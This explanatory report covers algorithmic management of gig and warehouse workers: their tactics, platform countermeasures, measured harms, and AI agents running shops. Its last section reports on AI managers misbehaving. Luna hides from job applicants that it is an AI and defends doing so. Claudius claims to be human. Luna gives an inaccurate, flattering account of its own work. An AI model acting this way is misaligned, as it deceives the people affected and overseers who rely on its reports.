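Amazon did not tell all its warehouse workers how it tracked them, and some found out by searching online. Workers asked questions and exchanged tricks on Reddit and the chat service Discord, but rarely in person. They mostly used the tricks alone. The researchers found little collective action and suggest that Amazon's efforts to prevent strikes and unions may be one reason.

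It is less clear how many workers use forums. The 16 interviewees relied on them, but the researchers had recruited all of them from the online communities they were studying. Cameron notes that most gig workers have not joined such forums.

Some researchers have built tools that let workers collect evidence together. *Beyond Riding* (2025) lists several, including FairFare, which deals with pay rates, and Gig2Gether. As the Oxford audit of Uber showed, hundreds of records can reveal a change in the pay formula that would be hard to prove from one driver's record of a bad week. Such evidence doesn't give workers the power to raise rates that a platform has cut, and *Beyond Riding* warns that drivers remain in a weak position compared with platforms.

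Not everyone can use what they learn, either. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticizes earlier research for assuming that all workers can use the same tactics, when their motives and resources differ. The driver who held out for $160 was able to wait, but someone who needed $40 for groceries that evening might have taken the first offer.

### Logging off together to raise fares

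Many platforms pay more when workers are scarce, and workers can create the scarcity themselves. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026), a study of food-delivery platforms, describes couriers in one area rejecting orders or going offline together. The algorithm detects a shortage and raises the fee, and the couriers log back on to collect it. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers were doing the same at Reagan National Airport several times a night.

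An invented example shows why logging off together is profitable but hard to organize. Suppose 100 drivers are waiting in an area, and the next fare rises by $6 for all of them if at least 40 log off. Each driver who logs off loses $3 in work.

| What happens | Each driver who logs off | Each driver who stays on | All 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs off | – | $0 | $0 |
| 40 log off | gains $3 | gains $6 | gain $480 |
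| Only 39 log off | loses $3 | $0 | lose $117 |
| 40 log off, but the platform caps the increase at $2 | loses $1 | gains $2 | gain $80 |

When 40 drivers log off, the group earns an extra $600 at a cost of $120. But the drivers who stay on gain twice as much as those who log off, so everyone would prefer to let others log off, which economists call free riding. If too many drivers free ride, the fare doesn't rise and those who logged off lose $3 each.

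A driver's best choice depends on what the others do. If 39 others have logged off, the next driver should join them, because that raises the driver's gain from nothing to $3. If 40 others have logged off, the driver should stay on and gain $6. Drivers could share the cost fairly by taking turns. If each logged off two times out of five, each would gain an average of $4.80 a round. Taking turns requires trust, which is easier to build among people who wait at the same airport every night than among strangers spread across a city.

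A platform can stop this without identifying the drivers involved by capping the increase, as the last row of the table shows. With a $2 cap, the drivers as a group would still gain $80, but each one who logged off would lose $1, so none would volunteer. The cap also applies when the shortage is genuine, so drivers who never took part lose money too.

### Pay rules that invite gaming

Drivers can also game surge pay individually, by choosing which trips to accept. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2022) is a mathematical study of this problem that informed a change in how Uber pays drivers. Uber used to multiply the normal fare during a surge. Suppose the normal rate is 50 cents a minute, and a surge doubles it but will end within ten minutes. A one-hour trip that starts now pays $60 instead of $30. A ten-minute trip pays $10 instead of $5, and a driver who then completes five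 more at the normal rate makes $35 in the hour. Drivers therefore have reason to refuse short trips and hold out for a long one, which leaves passengers with short trips waiting at the busiest time.

Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that multiplying fares in this way is not "incentive compatible", meaning drivers can earn more by refusing some trips than by accepting them all. They designed a pay rule that solves the problem and found that adding a fixed amount to each surge trip comes close to that rule. If Uber adds $10 in the example, the long trip pays $40. The short trip pays $15, and the five trips after it bring the total to $40 as well, so the driver no longer has a reason to refuse either one. The mathematical model also accounts for the wait between trips and drivers' uncertainty about when a surge will end.

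This change does not prevent drivers from logging off together. The $6 in the earlier example is itself a fixed amount added to each trip, and drivers can still trigger it by creating a shortage. The platform is vulnerable because it pays more in response to a signal that workers control. An AI agent that raised its offer after each refusal would have the same weakness, and workers would soon learn to refuse offers to get higher ones.

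### When the design of a platform leads to protest

Open protest is harder to organize when people work alone and may never meet. Ya-Wen Lei's *Delivering Solidarity* (2021) compares two ways of running food delivery in China to examine when protest happens anyway. The study used 68 interviews, direct observation, and records of 87 strikes and protests. Couriers on what Lei calls the "gig platform" can refuse orders and have the crowdsourced contracts that Chen and colleagues describe. Couriers on the "service platform" have the stricter, specialized contracts.

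Lei found that couriers on the gig platform were more likely to see their work as exploitative and to protest than couriers on the service platform, even though they had more freedom and were more isolated. Both groups were unhappy with the software. On the service platform, the contracts and the way the company organized the work limited couriers' grievances and left them less room to act together. On the gig platform, the software, the contracts and the way the work was organized all made the grievances worse, and couriers had more room to act together.

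The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the platform's design. For example, people who choose a crowdsourced contract may value their independence more, or have other income to fall back on during a strike. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that more automation means less protest. A supervisor who can cancel an unfair fine may prevent a strike, and a platform that replaces the supervisor with software loses that protection.

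An AI agent that manages people without human supervisors would lose it too. But the couriers Lei studied had one platform to protest against and thousands of colleagues with the same complaint. People who each do a single task for a different owner have neither, so they may not protest even if they are just as angry.

### How platform managers see resistance

Nearly all this research takes the workers' point of view. Dasgupta and colleagues instead held 37 interviews with 17 managers. The managers included data scientists, product managers and operations staff, and between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Dasgupta and colleagues divide the managers' response to workers' resistance into noticing it, framing it and acting on it.

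Managers often noticed a trick by luck, sometimes a week or two after it began. They looked for odd patterns in the data, such as unexplained payments or a courier who completed far too many orders in a short time. They discovered some tricks only when couriers across a whole market were using them. Sharing a trick therefore helps more workers but also makes it easier for the platform to detect.

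The managers then had to classify the couriers' behavior. They counted it as fraud when couriers marked an order as delivered and kept it, or when they posed as customers, ordered food, collected it and then canceled the order. In the second scheme, the platform had to pay the restaurant for food it had already prepared, and the restaurant gave the couriers a share. Managers called it "gaming" when couriers faked their location or exploited a loophole to raise their fees, and they treated strikes as a separate category. The boundaries are not always clear. Couriers who all reject orders at once could be gaming surge pricing or staging a protest, and the platform decides which it is.

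What managers did next depended on the company's priorities. One recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the business knew about a lot of fraud and ignored it because it was growing. Later, platforms set up specialist teams and added controls:

- One platform capped the fee for an order at £45. If couriers kept rejecting the order for more than 15 minutes, it told the customer that no riders were available.
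- The same platform made couriers enter a two-digit code from the customer at handover. A manager said this cut false deliveries to a tenth of their previous rate.
- It also used facial recognition to check that couriers were not lending out their accounts.
- Another manager described a ladder of penalties, from a notice to a warning, a temporary block and finally a permanent one.

Platforms also prepared for strikes. One had a "circuit breaker" that removed busy restaurants such as McDonald's from the app when there were too few couriers, so customers would not place orders that nobody could deliver. It also stopped releasing new software during strikes, partly because the press might credit the strikers with any crash. A manager there estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost only about 13,000 and called the sum "peanuts". The company worried more about its reputation, especially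 with investors. Another manager said no algorithm could fix a strike, because the company had to understand why couriers had stopped working. Some platforms held talks with couriers' representatives.

### Does resistance strengthen the system?

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that workers who exploit gaps in the software often end up helping the platform, which fixes the gaps with new controls that apply to everyone. When couriers rejected orders to push up fees, the fee cap limited earnings for all couriers. When some faked their location, the platform monitored everyone's more closely. The researchers compare this to unpaid software testing and think that workers' room to maneuver may shrink over time. They suggest that strikes may be more effective than secret tricks at winning concessions, even though platforms lose little by withstanding a strike.

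The interviews give good evidence that this happens, but not that it is the usual outcome. Managers can describe only the tricks they caught, so the study misses any that went undetected, and the managers said that couriers kept finding new ones. Ten of the 17 managers were working, or had last worked, for the same platform, and many of the most detailed examples came from that platform. The study has no pay records, so it cannot show whether couriers were worse off overall after a round of tricks and fixes. Some of the fixes probably helped honest couriers, because a courier who fakes a location to get orders takes them from someone who is actually there.

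An AI agent might go through the same cycle much faster. It could check each payment as it happened and change a rule the same day. Workers might also try to talk it out of the change, which they couldn't do with a fee formula. But some of the delay on the platforms was useful. One manager described meetings in which engineers discussed new measures with specialists in privacy and employment law, who told them what was allowed. An agent that rewrites its own rules overnight would skip this discussion unless its owner required it.

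## How much harm has been measured, and what causes it?

A platform's rules on deadlines, ratings and penalties can harm workers. A courier who runs a red light to be on time may end up in hospital, and a driver who loses an account by mistake may be unable to pay the rent. Most research on these harms uses one-time surveys of workers. Such surveys can show that injuries are more common among workers closely managed by software, but they cannot show that the software caused the injuries. Few studies can identify causes, and one of the best of them found a benefit.

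### Injuries and road crashes

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found that food-delivery workers on two wheels died on the job at a rate of 36 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 7 in construction, historically the city's deadliest industry, according to *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024). The rate accounts for part-time hours, and deaths are harder to misreport than minor injuries. But it does not show how many of these riders would have died delivering the same food for a restaurant without an app.

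Laskaris and colleagues also analyzed a survey the city ran in 2022. The platforms gave the city contact details for an estimated 122,539 people who had recently made deliveries, so the invitations reached far beyond forums and campaign groups. Only a few percent replied. Of the 1,650 current workers in the analysis, 21.9 percent had at some point been injured in an assault or suffered an injury that made them miss work, lose consciousness or seek medical care. 20.8 percent said someone had assaulted them while they were working, though not all of these assaults caused an injury.

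Delivery was the main or only job for two thirds of the workers, and 27.6 percent of them had been injured, compared with 10.3 percent of those who did it on the side. Part of the gap arises because people who depend on the apps work longer hours and more often ride e-bikes or mopeds, which carried more than twice the injury risk of cars. After adjustment for hours, vehicle, age and other differences, injuries were still 1.61 times as common among the dependent workers. The researchers suggest that people who need the money may work more intensely and take more risks. The survey did not measure either, and its top category for hours was "40 or more", so some of the remaining gap may come from people who work 60 or 70 hours.

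Studies from other countries also find that crashes are common. Alrashidi, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, combined results from 23 surveys and similar studies. They estimate that 25 percent of delivery workers have had a road accident and 43 percent have lower back disorders. Results varied widely between the studies, which covered different vehicles, traffic conditions and periods of time. One study looked at 22 Australian riders who were already seeking treatment for injuries, so it cannot show how common injuries are. The 25 percent estimate therefore suggests that accidents are widespread, but it cannot be taken as the rate in any particular city.

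Two studies from China come closer to identifying a cause. The country's dominant delivery platform entered different cities at different times. *Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in accidents in cities the platform had entered with the change over the same period in cities it had not. Accidents rose significantly after the platform arrived. A review of public health research, *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, cites a study of 18 Chinese cities that linked the arrival of delivery platforms to an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city per year.

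However, a platform's arrival also puts thousands of extra riders on the road, and some of them would crash even without tight deadlines. *Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* attributes the accidents to rigid delivery deadlines, and reports that the effect was larger where customers were more impatient and riders more vulnerable. This pattern fits the explanation, but the comparison between cities measures the effect of the whole business and cannot isolate that of the deadlines.

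### Stress and unpredictable work

The most useful study of stress covers employees, not gig workers. In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden, 91 percent of them on permanent contracts. They asked about 11 features of algorithmic management, such as automated task allocation, surveillance and performance feedback, and asked drivers an extra question about monitoring of their driving. They then grouped the workers by low, moderate or high exposure.

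The table shows how common each problem was compared with the low group, after adjusting for age, income, job tenure and other differences. A figure of 2 means the problem was twice as common.

| Problem | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Severe psychological distress | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Accident that led to sick leave in the past year | 1.48 | 1.92 |
| Frequent muscle or joint pain | 1.21 | 1.54 |
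| Frequent headaches | 1.15* | 1.68 |
| Sleep problems | 1.25* | 1.30* |

*Could be due to chance.

Distress, accidents and pain all became more common as exposure rose, as one would expect if the software were responsible. But only 84 people were in the high-exposure group, so the true ratio for accidents could plausibly be anywhere from 1.22 to 3.01. The researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and Instagram, where people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Distressed workers may also notice surveillance more, or describe it in worse terms. And people with existing health problems may be more likely to end up in jobs that software manages closely. Nilsson and colleagues consider this less plausible for accidents, which are single events and not lasting conditions.

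Not knowing how much work they will get is another source of stress for gig workers. Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 workers and surveyed 127 more in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on seven US platforms. One worker, an Instacart shopper in Houston, had logged more than 1,500 orders over 126 weeks. Her weekly pay varied between $300 and $1,100 even though she worked the same number of hours. A grocery courier in the same city used to get 10 to 15 orders a day, but within a few months got only four or five. The surveyed workers said they spent an average of 40 percent of their working hours waiting.

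The shopper's log is precise but covers only one person. The survey covers more people but was not a random sample, and Human Rights Watch says the results do not apply to other workers. The interviews are good evidence that workers find the swings stressful, and several workers said they planned to quit because of them. But the interviews can't show how much of the distress comes from unpredictability and how much from low pay.

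Paying by the job, which employers did long before they had algorithms, may also affect health more directly. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a study of Chinese delivery riders, cites research linking piece-rate pay to worse health than a salary, because it encourages workers to skip rest and exceed safe physical limits.

### Wrongful deactivation

Forty of the 127 Texas workers had lost access to an account at least once, temporarily or permanently. Nearly half of the 40 said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. Just over half of all respondents feared deactivation.

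These answers don't give an error rate for deactivations in general. Workers whom a platform has cleared can return to work, so they are more likely to answer a survey of platform workers than those it has permanently removed, which would make the share of mistakes look too high. But some workers deactivated by mistake never appeal or lose their appeal, which would make the share look too low. Forty cases are too few to tell which effect is larger.

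Seattle has better records because in 2021 it gave ride-hailing drivers a legal right to challenge a deactivation. *Deactivation with and without Representation* analyzed about 1,400 verified cases from the first 19 months, along with a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. Verified cases are much better evidence than workers' memories, but they cover only drivers whose cases entered the system. To find the true error rate, researchers would need to examine a random sample of all deactivations, including those nobody challenged.

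Seattle later adopted a broader law for app-based workers. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber* reports that 249 workers had sought information about the law since enforcement began in January 2025, and that staff had helped more than 30 get back onto an app. Some deactivations can therefore be reversed, but the office's count depends on how many workers know the office exists.

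People make some of the mistakes too. Drivers in the Seattle focus groups said they had lost accounts because of passenger complaints that were false, retaliatory or racially motivated, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Uber told the newspaper that people control its evaluation process and decide whether a deactivation is justified. If both accounts are accurate, human reviewers can accept false complaints.

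### Unequal treatment

A platform that acts on customers' complaints and ratings can penalize workers because customers are prejudiced, even if no one at the company intends it. In Texas, 34 of the 127 workers told Human Rights Watch that they had experienced racial discrimination while working, 54 reported verbal abuse, and 16 reported sexual harassment or assault. These are self-reports from a small sample, and they do not show how often such incidents affected workers' ratings or accounts.

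Workers also face unequal risks. Laskaris and colleagues found that New York couriers who took the survey in a language other than English were 1.68 times as likely to report an assault as those who took it in English, after adjusting for vehicle, hours and how much they depended on the work. The two groups had similar injury rates. In Sweden, 26 percent of workers born outside the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries had high exposure to algorithmic management, compared with 7 percent of other workers. Nilsson and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and it may arise because immigrants more often get jobs in the most automated workplaces.

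None of these studies shows that software treated two similar workers differently because of their race or nationality. A platform could test this directly by using its own records to compare what happens to drivers of different races after identical complaints. There is reasonable evidence that the burdens of gig work are unequal, but much weaker evidence about how much of that inequality the platforms' decisions cause.

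### What workers gain

The freedom to choose when to work has a measurable value. Suppose a driver can earn $20 for an hour's work on Tuesday or on Wednesday. On Tuesday the driver is free and would work for as little as $12. On Wednesday the driver's child is ill, and the driver would not work for less than $35. With a free choice, the driver works only on Tuesday and ends up $8 better off. If the job requires a fixed shift on both days, the driver gains $8 on Tuesday but loses the equivalent of $15 on Wednesday, and would do better to refuse it.

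*The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen, 2019) applied this reasoning to Uber's records of when drivers worked and what they could earn each hour, to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept and how it changed from hour to hour. The economists concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work, above that minimum, as they would under less flexible arrangements. They also estimated that drivers would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they had to work inflexible schedules at the same pay.

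This estimate comes from a statistical model, not an experiment in which some drivers had fixed shifts. Chen had also worked for Uber, and the records predate dynamic pricing. Still, the result is based on drivers' behavior rather than survey answers, and the gain is large enough that modest errors in the model would not eliminate it. Drivers gain from being able to log on and off at will. Hidden fares and strict acceptance rates do not contribute to that gain, and a platform could drop both without imposing fixed hours.

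Not everyone benefits equally, because a driver who needs to work 60 hours a week to pay the rent has little choice about when to work. Many couriers work far less. On the food-delivery platform Wolt, couriers averaged about eight hours a week in 2024, and 87 percent of those surveyed said they preferred being contractors to being employees. Both figures come from the company, which has an interest in keeping couriers as contractors. But FAOS's *Working time patterns on digital platforms* (2025), which summarizes a Danish study of six years of Wolt's data, also reports that most couriers work only sporadically or part-time for a limited period. In New York City's survey, by contrast, most couriers relied on the apps for a living.

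Workers may also prefer software to a human boss for some tasks. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from lists. Half the workers, chosen at random, got their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half got theirs from a person. The same rule determined the lists in both groups. The machine group rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and collected products 16 to 18 percent faster. A second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results.

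Because the machine was assigned at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys. A worker with a bad list may suspect a human distributor of favoritism, but has less reason to suspect a machine of it. The finding is narrow, though, because the machine only handed out lists. It did not set a deadline, cut anyone's pay or close an account. Binns and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms' management decisions to be less fair and less trustworthy than a human manager's. People may reasonably accept a machine that divides up the work and object to one that decides whether they keep their jobs.

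### Is it the software?

The harm could come from the software itself, from the objective a company gives it, or from the contract, which determines who pays for waiting time and injuries. These usually change together, so most studies cannot separate their effects. The Alibaba experiment changed only the apparent manager and kept the rule and the workers' contracts the same. Workers were more satisfied when the manager appeared to be a machine. This suggests that taking orders from software is not harmful in itself, at least for simple tasks over a couple of weeks.

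The Swedish survey complicates this conclusion. Its workers had secure jobs, so insecure contracts cannot explain why distress and accidents were more common among those with the most algorithmic management. But companies with the tightest schedules may also buy the most software. A warehouse that requires 400 items an hour would be a hard place to work even if a human supervisor did the counting. Nilsson and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not tell which workers had jobs in e-commerce, where competition is intense and the pace is high.

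Comparing Uber with Wolt comes closer to holding the contract constant. For *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022), one of the researchers worked as a Wolt courier for six months and talked to other couriers. Wolt, like Uber, used software to manage independent contractors, but unlike Uber it did not penalize couriers or reduce their pay. When a restaurant was running late, couriers could ask a human support team to cancel the order. The couriers spoke positively about the work, and Kusk and Bossen call the system "lenient algorithmic management".

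This favorable picture warrants caution. According to Notes from Below's *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen*, Wolt had a near monopoly on food delivery in cities such as Copenhagen, which would leave couriers who disliked its terms with few other apps to try. In 2022 Wolt published a report on how its algorithms worked, but no independent body had audited it. Kayser-Bril (2022), in *Wolt*, asked three couriers about the report and found that their experiences did not always match it. Even the couriers in the favorable study had to organize their shifts around busy periods and combine orders to earn enough.

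Wolt's leniency may also depend on where it operates and who works for it. Danish residents have public health care whoever employs them, while 48 of the 127 workers in Texas had no health insurance, so an injury costs a Texan contractor more. A student who delivers for a few hours a week can also tolerate an evening without orders more easily than someone with no other income. The ethnography shows that a company can manage contractors with software and choose not to punish them, but it did not count crashes or measure stress, so it cannot show that Wolt's couriers were safer.

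### What happened when China changed the clock

Chinese platforms provide a closer test of the objective's effect, because the same companies have kept their software and changed what it rewards. The average delivery in China took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2017, according to a media investigation that Sixth Tone reported on, and many riders broke traffic rules to keep up. In *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025), a Shanghai traffic police officer says the algorithms affected riders' delivery times and pay assessments, which led them to run red lights and ride against traffic.

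In late 2024, platforms began replacing fines for late deliveries with a points system. A late rider loses points from a service score instead of money, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025). Some platforms also gave riders fewer orders at once. One rider told China Daily that he used to get up to 12 orders at a time and now gets six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines.

In the summer of 2026, platforms began testing a system that pauses delivery countdowns at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) explains that the system combines live traffic-light data with each rider's location, direction and route. When a rider stops at a red light, the app adds the wait to the time allowed for the order.

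Suppose an order has a 30-minute limit, and a rider needs 27 minutes to collect and deliver it, plus five minutes at red lights. Under the old system, a rider who stops takes 32 minutes and is late, while one who runs every light is on time. Under the new system, the rider who stops gets 35 minutes, so both are on time.

The new clock removes the penalty for stopping at red lights, but riders who are paid per order can still fit more orders into an evening by running the lights. Changing the objective therefore removes only part of the incentive to rush if pay still rewards speed. The platform once used surveillance to enforce a dangerous deadline, but relaxing that deadline required even more tracking, because the platform has to know which light each rider is waiting at.

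Li reports that traffic violations and accidents involving riders fell after Shanghai's earlier reforms, but gives no figures or comparison with other cities. The red-light system began in Suzhou on July 31, in parts of Beijing on August 13, and in Wuxi and Qingdao on August 17. Because the start dates differ, researchers could get better evidence by comparing crashes in these places with crashes in cities that did not yet have the system, using the same method as the study of platforms' arrival. The largest platform, Meituan, expects the system to cover more than a million riders by the end of 2026.

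### What the contract adds

The contract affects how many hours people work and what happens after something goes wrong. In Chile, an International Labour Organization study cited by Human Rights Watch found that app couriers worked about 62 hours a week, compared with 45 for couriers who were employees, and earned the same or less. Longer hours mean more time in traffic and more fatigue. A British study of 339 motorcycle couriers, included in a review by Alrashidi and colleagues, found significant differences in risk between gig workers and couriers employed directly by restaurants. But the gig workers rode for about twice as long each day, so comparing only how many in each group had crashed would exaggerate their risk per hour.

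A worker's contract determines who bears the cost of an injury. A Texas worker for the grocery platform Shipt tripped over a curb, broke her arm, and could not work for two and a half months. Shipt paid some of her medical bills and part of her lost earnings, but she still fell far behind on her bills. The fall could have happened to any delivery worker. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* explains that calling workers independent contractors lets companies avoid obligations that include safety protections and compensation for injuries. A company that does not pay for injuries also has less financial reason to prevent them.

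van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, questions whether algorithmic management is the main source of insecurity at all. Drawing on five years of research on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, van Doorn argues that researchers should look at how gig workers manage risk. This fits the New York survey, in which people who depended on the apps had more injuries than people who used the same apps for extra money. Both groups had the same software and contractor status, but only one could easily afford to log off.

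### What this means for AI agents

It is unclear how much of the harm comes from each cause, because no study has randomly assigned workers to different deadlines or contracts and then counted injuries. But the evidence suggests that objectives and contracts matter more than the software. Workers liked software that divided tasks by a neutral rule, Wolt used similar tools without penalties, and China's platforms are trying to make riders safer by changing what counts toward delivery time.

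If that reading is right, replacing a platform's software with an AI agent would change less than it seems to. Suppose an owner tells an agent to get every meal delivered within 30 minutes and hires riders who earn nothing while they wait and pay for their own injuries. The riders would have the same reason to run red lights, even if the agent wrote to them politely. Either an agent or an ordinary dispatch program would probably do less harm than today's platforms if the deadline were longer and the riders were insured.

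The software still matters because it makes some rules practical to enforce. Without it, a company could not have timed a million riders on every trip and fined them for being a few minutes late. AI agents extend this to work that used to be hard to score. An agent can read every message a worker sends to a customer and judge whether the tone was friendly enough, so an owner could start penalizing people for things no platform used to measure.

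## What happened when AI agents were given staff to manage?

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how well AI agents can run real companies, opened two of the best-documented businesses in which agents manage staff. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Both have mostly been forgetful and disorganized rather than harsh, and Luna was slower to punish lateness than a gig platform would be. The evidence comes from the lab's own blog posts and from journalists who visited, and it covers only a handful of workers, so it shows what can happen under an AI manager but not how often.

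### The vending machines that came first

Andon Labs began with vending machines and similar small shops. In Project Vend, run with the AI company Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, and Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. It also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a second phase, Claudius got a better model and tools for tracking customers and stock. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic still found Claudius worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

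Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The lab watched for misbehavior, such as deception and scamming customers, and measured how well the agents did the job.

Luna could be talked into things too. When the shop's first customer said he might make a YouTube video about his visit, Luna gave him a sweatshirt worth about $70, but it refused a reporter who asked for a discount on a candle. An agent this inconsistent with customers costs its owner money, and as a manager it could also reward whichever employees argue best.

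### How Luna hired its staff

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). NBC News reports in *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* (2026) that the lab also helped Luna by giving it a list of early priorities, which included hiring someone to run the shop, and approved its larger purchases.

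Luna wrote the job advertisement, set the pay and posted the vacancy on Indeed. By its own count, more than 100 people applied. It turned down students because they had no retail experience, then interviewed about 20 people on Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes and Luna did most of the talking, according to the trade site RetailWire. That left little time to learn about the candidates. Luna offered jobs to about half of them, RetailWire reports.

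Luna paid its one male employee $24 an hour and its two female employees $22. None got health benefits. Luna told the Times that the man had more experience, which may be true, since he had worked in retail for a long time. Three people are too few to reveal a pattern of discrimination. A better test would show a recruiter pairs of applicants who are identical except that one, chosen at random, is described as belonging to a minority group. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions* used this design in Ecuador to compare AI recruiters with human ones, and notes that few controlled experiments have compared the judgments of the two.

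### Why Luna did not say it was an AI

Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When someone at the lab asked why, it replied that saying so in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Several candidates were wary anyway, and one could not understand why the interviewer would not show its face. The painter Luna chose for the shop's mural also did not know at first that Luna was an AI, and told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam".

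A language model's explanation of its own behavior may not give the real cause, but Luna's describes a real incentive. An agent with a vacancy to fill has a reason to hide things because, as with Uber's hidden fares, applicants cannot object to what they do not know about. People decided what to hide at Uber, whereas nobody appears to have told Luna to hide anything at Andon Market.

Luna may also have been wrong about what puts applicants off. *Voice AI in Firms*, a 2025 field experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants the AI interviewed received 12 percent more job offers than those a human interviewed. Counting all applicants, hired or not, those the AI interviewed were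 also 17 percent more likely to be in the job after a month.

The very large sample and random assignment make this strong evidence that AI can conduct a useful interview for this kind of job. It is weaker evidence about Luna, because human recruiters made every hiring decision in the experiment. Applicants were also choosing only an interviewer, and many who would happily talk to an AI for fifteen minutes might not want to work for one.

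### Cameras and schedules

Luna can look at still images from a security camera in the shop. When one showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, who founded the lab with Axel Backlund, told NBC News that this felt "dystopian". A platform's engineers would have had to decide that phone use mattered and build a way to detect it, whereas Luna needed only a handbook it could edit and a camera, which the shop would probably have had anyway.

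Luna was much worse at scheduling staff. The day after the shop opened, it lost the schedule and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Later that month, its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. By then the business had lost $13,000.

Some of Luna's mistakes used up other people's free time. It booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked Leah Stamm, who works for the lab, to be there the next morning. It also approved a schedule that had someone work seven days in a row. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing a report by the technology publication The Decoder, points out that this can entitle a worker to extra pay under California law. Andon Labs, as the employer, would be liable for that pay.

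Other mistakes left employees unable to help customers. Two staff members of a psychiatry division at a Boston hospital visited in June and tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash or a card because nobody had given employees permission to do so. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

Luna gave a more flattering account of its job in a post archived as *On Running a Real Business*, where it wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, including changes to employees' schedules. The post is weak evidence because Luna also told NBC News that it had signed the lease, which a human did, and ordered tea, which the shop does not sell.

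### The dismissal, step by step

On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, and said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss doing so. The Next Web and TechFeed give the fullest accounts of what happened:

1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness would lead to dismissal.
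2. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 and let the rest pass.
3. Over several months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. It had lost track of the handbook and did not consider dismissal.
4. The lab told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and its rules on dismissal, and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
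5. Luna found the rules but recommended only another warning.
6. Someone at the lab pointed out that the worker had already had several formal discussions, including a written warning. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, which was a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.
7. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

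There were other complaints besides lateness. The worker asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then changed its mind. The worker bought them anyway, according to the lab's post as recounted in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Another time, Luna replied "STOP" when the worker announced a trip to a store while nobody else was there to watch the shop.

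The accounts disagree about whether the worker had been warned. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that Luna let all the lateness go without a warning. Scottish Legal News (*And finally… misanthropic*), The Next Web and TechFeed report that the worker had received earlier warnings. Their version is more likely, because it explains why Luna changed its recommendation when the lab reminded it of those warnings.

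"AI fires human" overstates Luna's role in these events. Andon Labs raised the question of dismissal, and when Luna suggested something milder, the lab supplied a fact that made the milder option look inadequate. The lab has acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge", according to Pirate Wires (2026). A human also had to deliver the news, because Luna advised that the worker should hear it in a conversation.

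Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. There was no human-run shop to compare with, but the handbook called for a formal warning after the third late arrival in a month, which supports this. A gig platform would have acted sooner too. Uber built its required acceptance rate into software that could check every driver after every offer, while Luna's attendance rule was a paragraph in a document and had no effect until something made Luna open it.

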